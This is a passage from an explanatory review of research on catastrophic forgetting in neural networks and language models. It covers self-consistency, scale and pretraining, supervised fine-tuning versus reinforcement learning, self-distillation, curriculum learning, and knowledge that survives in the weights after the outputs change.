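Kamath and colleagues' experiment raises the question of whether forgetting requires a change of task. *Forgetting is Everywhere* proposes a definition of forgetting that does not mention tasks. If a learner trains on data drawn from its own predictions, the data give it no new information, so on average its predictions should not change. If they do, the learner has lost information. The paper calls a learner self-consistent if its predictions stay the same on average under this training, and it measures the "propensity to forget" by how far the predictions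 drift, on average, over a number of such steps.

A coin gives a simple example. A Bayesian learner whose counts, including its prior assumptions, stand at 4 heads and 1 tail predicts heads with probability 4/5. If it imagines a toss from its own prediction, it will move to 5/6 after heads and 4/6 after tails. The average is

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

so it is self-consistent. Now take a learner that stores a single number s, predicts heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and takes a gradient step of size 1 on the usual classification loss. If it also starts at 0.8, it moves to 0.830 after heads and 0.643 after tails, for an average of about 0.793. It has become slightly less sure of what it knew, without meeting any new evidence.

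The paper proves that exact Bayesian updating always passes the test, even when the learner's model of the world is wrong. A large network can only approximate it, as elastic weight consolidation does.

Gradient descent failed the test in every setting tried. Small networks trained on fixed data for regression, classification and generation all had a propensity to forget above zero, and it varied during training. In a classification task, this propensity jumped when new classes arrived. In an agent learning to balance a pole from rewards, whose behaviour keeps changing its data, it rose and fell with the loss.

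Some forgetting of this kind appears to be useful. In experiments that varied the optimiser's momentum or the number of parameters in a regression problem, the settings that trained fastest had a moderate propensity to forget, not the lowest. Too little forgetting slowed adaptation, and too much made learning unstable.

These results do not show that gradient descent must forget catastrophically. The coin learner's drift of 0.007 counts as forgetting by this definition, but it is tiny, and a network can drift slightly and still do well on every old task. Like the usual measures of forgetting, this one gives a perfect score to a learner that ignores all new data. The paper leaves open whether exact Bayesian updating is the only useful rule that never forgets in this sense.

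## Fine-tuning large language models

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge mixture of text, then fine-tune it on narrower data, such as instructions paired with good answers. The fine-tuning data usually includes none of the pretraining text, so the model trains on a very broad task A and then on task B. Graldi and colleagues saw that a broad first task can reduce later forgetting in small networks. If that effect grows with scale, forgetting might stop mattering in practice, even with gradient descent unchanged.

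### Do size and pretraining protect a model?

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pretrained image networks on 14 million labelled photographs. They fine-tuned these networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. A vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task with 5.7 million parameters and less than half a percent with 86.7 million. In earlier work, a network trained from scratch lost close to 40% on the same kind of split, and about 20% with elastic weight consolidation.

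ResNets trained from random weights forgot about the same amount at every size. Pretrained networks might forget less only because they do better on the first task, so the researchers stopped their fine-tuning early, when both kinds of network had equal accuracy on that task. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Their features for classes from different tasks also overlapped less, averaging 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a pretrained ResNet, compared with 0.91 in the same network trained from scratch. This fits French's 1991 argument that overlapping representations cause forgetting.

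The pretraining task itself fared much worse. This table gives accuracy on the original photographs before and after fine-tuning on a small dataset.

| Network | After pretraining | After CIFAR-10 | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 5.7 million parameters | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer, 86.7 million parameters | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet, 62.6 million parameters | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

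The larger transformer kept far more than the smaller one, but the large ResNet lost nearly everything after training on house numbers. People usually most want a language model to keep its knowledge from pretraining, so these numbers matter more than the loss on a previous fine-tuning task. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, training each one on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best joint performance on the two improved with model size.

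Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, started with T0, a language model already trained on 50 datasets of language tasks phrased as instructions. They taught it eight new tasks in turn, such as writing haiku and answering questions about COVID-19. Without old data, even one new task made the model forget catastrophically. When they replayed 1% of the old training data, a version with 11 billion parameters ended at 99.8% of the scores it could reach by training on each task separately, and a version with 3 billion ended at 98.0%. The larger model's accuracy on 12 datasets that were never replayed fell only from 65.6% to 64.4%.

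Even 1% of each old dataset adds up when there are many datasets. The researchers treated each one as 100,000 examples, so 1% of 50 datasets is 50,000 old examples. With 100,000 examples for a new task, old data made up a third of the training mix. At 0.25%, which already gave almost perfect stability in tests with a single new task, old data made up about a ninth.

Scialom and colleagues credit the success to pretraining rather than model size. A much smaller pretrained model also kept most of what it learned, while a model with 3 billion parameters and random starting weights did badly. However, the random model hardly learned the tasks, so its poor results reflect weak learning more than forgetting. When trained on haiku alone, it scored 9.6, against 63.0 for its pretrained counterpart.

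A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* that forgetting gets worse as models get larger. They fine-tuned the BLOOMZ models on five of the same tasks in sequence, with no replay, and tested general abilities that none of the tasks taught. On questions about academic subjects, the average relative drop in score over the five stages was 9.5% with 1.1 billion parameters and 18.4% with 7.1 billion. They suggest that the larger models lost more because they started from higher scores.

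| Parameters | Subject questions, before | After | Reading comprehension, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 27.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 42.7% | 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 48.8% | 33.1% |

Both tests offer four answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25%. On the subject questions, every model ended at about that level. The small models fell less because they had started barely above it, and expressing the drop as a percentage of the original score does not correct for this. On reading comprehension, the smallest model lost 81% of its margin over guessing and the largest lost 66%. These results show that a model with 7 billion parameters can lose most of a general ability in five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, but they do not show that larger models are more fragile.

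The three studies differed in what they measured and how they trained their models. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer mostly measured whether a fine-tuned network kept an earlier fine-tuning task that had its own output layer, and they compared the best trade-offs across several learning rates. Scialom and colleagues replayed old data. Luo, Yang and colleagues used one learning rate and no replay, and tested whether models kept what they had learned in pretraining. Training before fine-tuning also had mixed effects. General instruction training, on a wide variety of tasks at once, reduced LLaMA's forgetting during later fine-tuning, but similar training increased BLOOM's.

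### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The experiments so far mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

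Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings so that they could compare the two methods at the same accuracy on a new task. They then tested the models on older benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new task and left the old scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with a substantial loss on the old benchmarks. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old scores. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

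Their explanation is about how far the model's outputs move. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p, q) = sum over all answers of p(answer) × log(p(answer) / q(answer))

The KL divergence between two distributions, p and q, is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal use the original model's output distribution as p and the fine-tuned model's as q. They average the divergence over prompts from the new task, so computing it requires no old data.

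They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any digit of the right parity as correct, so many different output distributions had perfect accuracy. When they plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against the KL divergence on digits, the results for all the training methods fell on one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when weighted by importance as in elastic weight consolidation, and changes in hidden activity accounted for 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

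An example shows why reinforcement learning changes the outputs less than supervised training does. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the original network answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and "3" with probability 0.2. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct parity and 0 otherwise removes "3" and rescales the rest, so "4" has probability 0.75 and "2" has 0.25. Supervised training on the label "2" gives "2" probability 1. Both methods always get the parity right, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 for reinforcement learning and log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 for supervised training.

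Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that rescaling the probabilities of the correct answers always gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original, and that in an idealised setting reinforcement learning converges to the closest one the model can represent. Their formula for closeness puts the new distribution first, whereas the best predictor of forgetting puts the original first. This mismatch matters less, because the two versions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network (93% and 96%). A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a convex set of possible output distributions, which a neural network does not generally have.

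Three further tests suggest that the training data matter more than the algorithm:

- When the small network received labels drawn from the closest perfect distribution, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning.
- Supervised training on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning.
- On the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also penalises wrong ones. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

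The first section's argument still applies here, since the loss on the new task has no term for the old ones. But the model trains on answers it generates itself, so its earlier training keeps influencing the data. This is a kind of memory that needs no storage. The method fails when a model never produces a correct answer, because it then never earns a reward to learn from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also do not know why a shift on new prompts predicts damage on unrelated ones, and they have not tested the rule on the largest models.

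### Self-distillation

Often there are good examples to learn from but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into training data that stay close to the model's own outputs:

1. A copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with an expert's answer and an instruction to answer in its own way.
2. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the question and writes an answer.
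3. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's.

On tool calls, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% when acting as the teacher. The teacher's outputs were also closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than those of a model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning (1.26). A model trained by self-distillation on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning lost each skill once training on the next began. A good teacher was not enough by itself, since training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers did worse than training on the student's own.

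The method also worked for new facts. The model learned about natural disasters of 2025 from Wikipedia articles and answered 89% of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. A model that could look up the right article each time scored 91% on the first set of questions and 100% on the indirect ones. Many systems in 2026 learn after deployment this way, using an external memory or the prompt without changing the weights, which avoids the problem of forgetting.

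Self-distillation limits how far a model's outputs move, whereas sparse memory fine-tuning limits how many weights change. Self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from an example in its prompt, so it works better in larger models. On the science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. These scores measure performance on the new task rather than forgetting. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that some loss of earlier abilities remains, and that the method struggles when the model has to change its behaviour radically, for instance by starting to write out its reasoning.

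Later work is more cautious. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) links failures of self-distillation in reasoning models to "forking suppression", apparently a loss of the points at which a line of reasoning can branch. It studies models trained on mathematics questions with checkable answers, so it is more relevant to what models can learn from self-distillation than to what they forget.

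### A model with an old and a new behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, reduce fine-tuning to a model whose outputs are a mixture:

β × (old behaviour) + (1 − β) × (new behaviour)

Forgetting can happen in two ways here. In "mass forgetting", the share β, which is between 0 and 1, falls to zero and the model stops producing the old behaviour. In "drift", the model still produces the old behaviour, but in a changed form.

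Suppose the two behaviours never produce the same output, and the model represents each one perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone then has the loss

log(1 / (1 − β))

The loss on new data is 0.69 when the model gives the old behaviour a weight β of 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, however well the model knows it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that this also happens when the behaviours are overlapping bell curves. If replay makes old examples a share λ of the training data, the best β is λ, so the model keeps the old behaviour in proportion to that share.

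For reinforcement learning, they use the KL divergence from the model to a target that contains the old behaviour with share α. In the case without overlap, the loss is

β × log(β/α) + (1 − β) × log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

With α = 0.5, this is 0.37 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0.5, where training keeps the old share. With bell curves, the old behaviour can also drift, but the drift shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the curves. It depends on their overlap, which is 0.61 when they are 2 standard deviations apart and 0.0003 when they are 8 apart. Replay does not change the best β in this case and only ensures that small batches contain some old examples.

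This comparison favours reinforcement learning because its target includes the old behaviour and the target of supervised training does not. If supervised training had the same mixed target, its best β would also be α. If reinforcement learning had only the new behaviour as its target, its β would also go to zero. So whether the old behaviour survives depends on the target, not on the direction of the KL divergence. The analysis therefore does not by itself explain the results in *RL's Razor*, where the reward did not measure old behaviour and no penalty held the model near its starting point.

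The mixture also leaves out prompts. A language model can give new answers to new prompts and old answers to old ones, so its developers may want β to be zero on the new prompts. Without prompts, fitting the new data alone requires β = 0 and fitting the old data alone requires β = 1, so there is no joint solution. The mixture is therefore most useful when old and new behaviour are alternative responses to the same prompts, such as two styles of answering one question.

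Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan apply the same analysis to three recent methods. They predict that self-distillation keeps the old behaviour as long as the expert example has some effect on the teacher. TTT-Discover, which favours high-reward answers, keeps it only if a strong enough penalty anchors the model to its earlier outputs. OAPL reweights the outputs of a frozen reference model, so it can keep only behaviours that the reference still has.

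### Must different optima cause forgetting?

In curriculum learning, a model trains on easy problems first and harder ones later. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, conclude that forgetting in this setting "cannot be completely eliminated". They argue that the best weights for the easy tasks differ from the best weights for the hard ones, and that a curriculum would save no training time if they were the same.

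Their proof gives task t the loss

(Lₜ/2) × |w − wₜ|²

where wₜ is the best setting of the weights for that task and Lₜ is a positive number that increases from task to task. This loss rises in every direction away from wₜ, so each task has exactly one perfect setting. The proof also assumes that successive tasks have different perfect settings. Therefore no joint solution exists, and the average loss over all the tasks is above zero at any weights whatever. The result is correct under these assumptions, but it would hold just as well for mixed training.

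The argument that a model must forget A because training on B ends at different weights does not carry over to overparameterised models, whose losses have flat directions. In the first section's two-weight example, training on B moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2), and the model forgot nothing about A. The experiments above show that large models can forget, but this argument does not prove that they must.

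The paper also claims that elastic weight consolidation with the right strength can reduce forgetting to zero in the same setting, but this contradicts its own formula. With one weight and two tasks, where L₁ = 1, w₁ = 1, L₂ = 2 and w₂ = 2, training to convergence on the second task leaves an average loss of 0.25. The recommended penalty moves the weight to 5/3 and lowers the average loss to about 0.17, the smallest possible value.

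The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained three language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems in order of difficulty. Without any protection against forgetting, average accuracy on the tasks fell by only 0.5% to 2.4%, relative to accuracy just after training on each task. Moving from the 3-billion to the 7-billion version of Qwen halved or nearly halved this drop on two of the three datasets and slightly increased it on the third. With a version of elastic weight consolidation that estimates each weight's importance from selected training examples, accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Training on harder problems had improved accuracy on easier ones, which is possible only because the tasks share so much.

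### Hidden or erased

All these studies judge forgetting mainly by the model's outputs, but knowledge can survive in the weights after the outputs change. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Kotha and colleagues, who found that a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that brief training on a few old examples can also restore such abilities, and named the effect "spurious forgetting".

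Palit and colleagues found that a model can partly recover old knowledge without being trained on it again. They trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, until it could recall every fact. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with those of B. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined for good. Yang, Jones and colleagues also saw recovery, but they trained on articles in a fixed cycle, and the recovery came before old articles were repeated. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the facts about A never reappeared in training. When the new facts overlapped with both groups, recall of both declined slowly without first collapsing.

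A two-layer network reproduced the collapse and recovery. It stores each fact as a link from a key (the person) to a value (the answer), and the keys share a component. If all the new answers come from one half of the vocabulary, the early updates push the hidden states of every key, old and new, in the same direction, towards that half. The answers to the facts about A are in the other half, so the network stops producing them. But the differences between the hidden states of the old keys hardly change. Even at the lowest point, the network still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for most of those facts.

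Recovery comes from normalisation, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the part of the state that is specific to one fact has length 1. With no common shift, it makes up the whole state. If the common shift grows to 3, the specific part shrinks to 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 of the rescaled length. At first this helps the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift weakens the correct signal, so training reduces it. At a shift of 0.5, the specific part rises to about 0.89 of the rescaled length, and the old facts are readable again.

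But small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. Palit and colleagues confirmed this account with two interventions. Removing the common shift from a transformer trained on the biographies eliminated the collapse, and removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long models keep knowledge that no longer shows in their output. They pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules, half of them in the main experiment. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules in their own output. But when those rules appeared in the input, the models could still use them to predict what came next, and this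 ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

When the model stops using the deleted rules in its output, it is partly learning correctly, since the new data never use them. But nothing in the new data requires it to lose the ability to understand them. Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute this loss of understanding to random noise in the updates, which slowly shifts the weights. The time this takes grows with the inverse square of the learning rate, whereas the time to change the output grows with the inverse. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the output therefore takes about ten times as many steps to change, but the underlying knowledge takes about a hundred times as many to fade. Weight decay sped up the fading, and a penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it.

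When a transformer pretrained on two languages was fine-tuned on one, its output also changed long before its internal representations did. Luo, Lee and colleagues take this as a warning about safety training, because a model that has stopped showing an unwanted behaviour may still have everything it needs to produce it.
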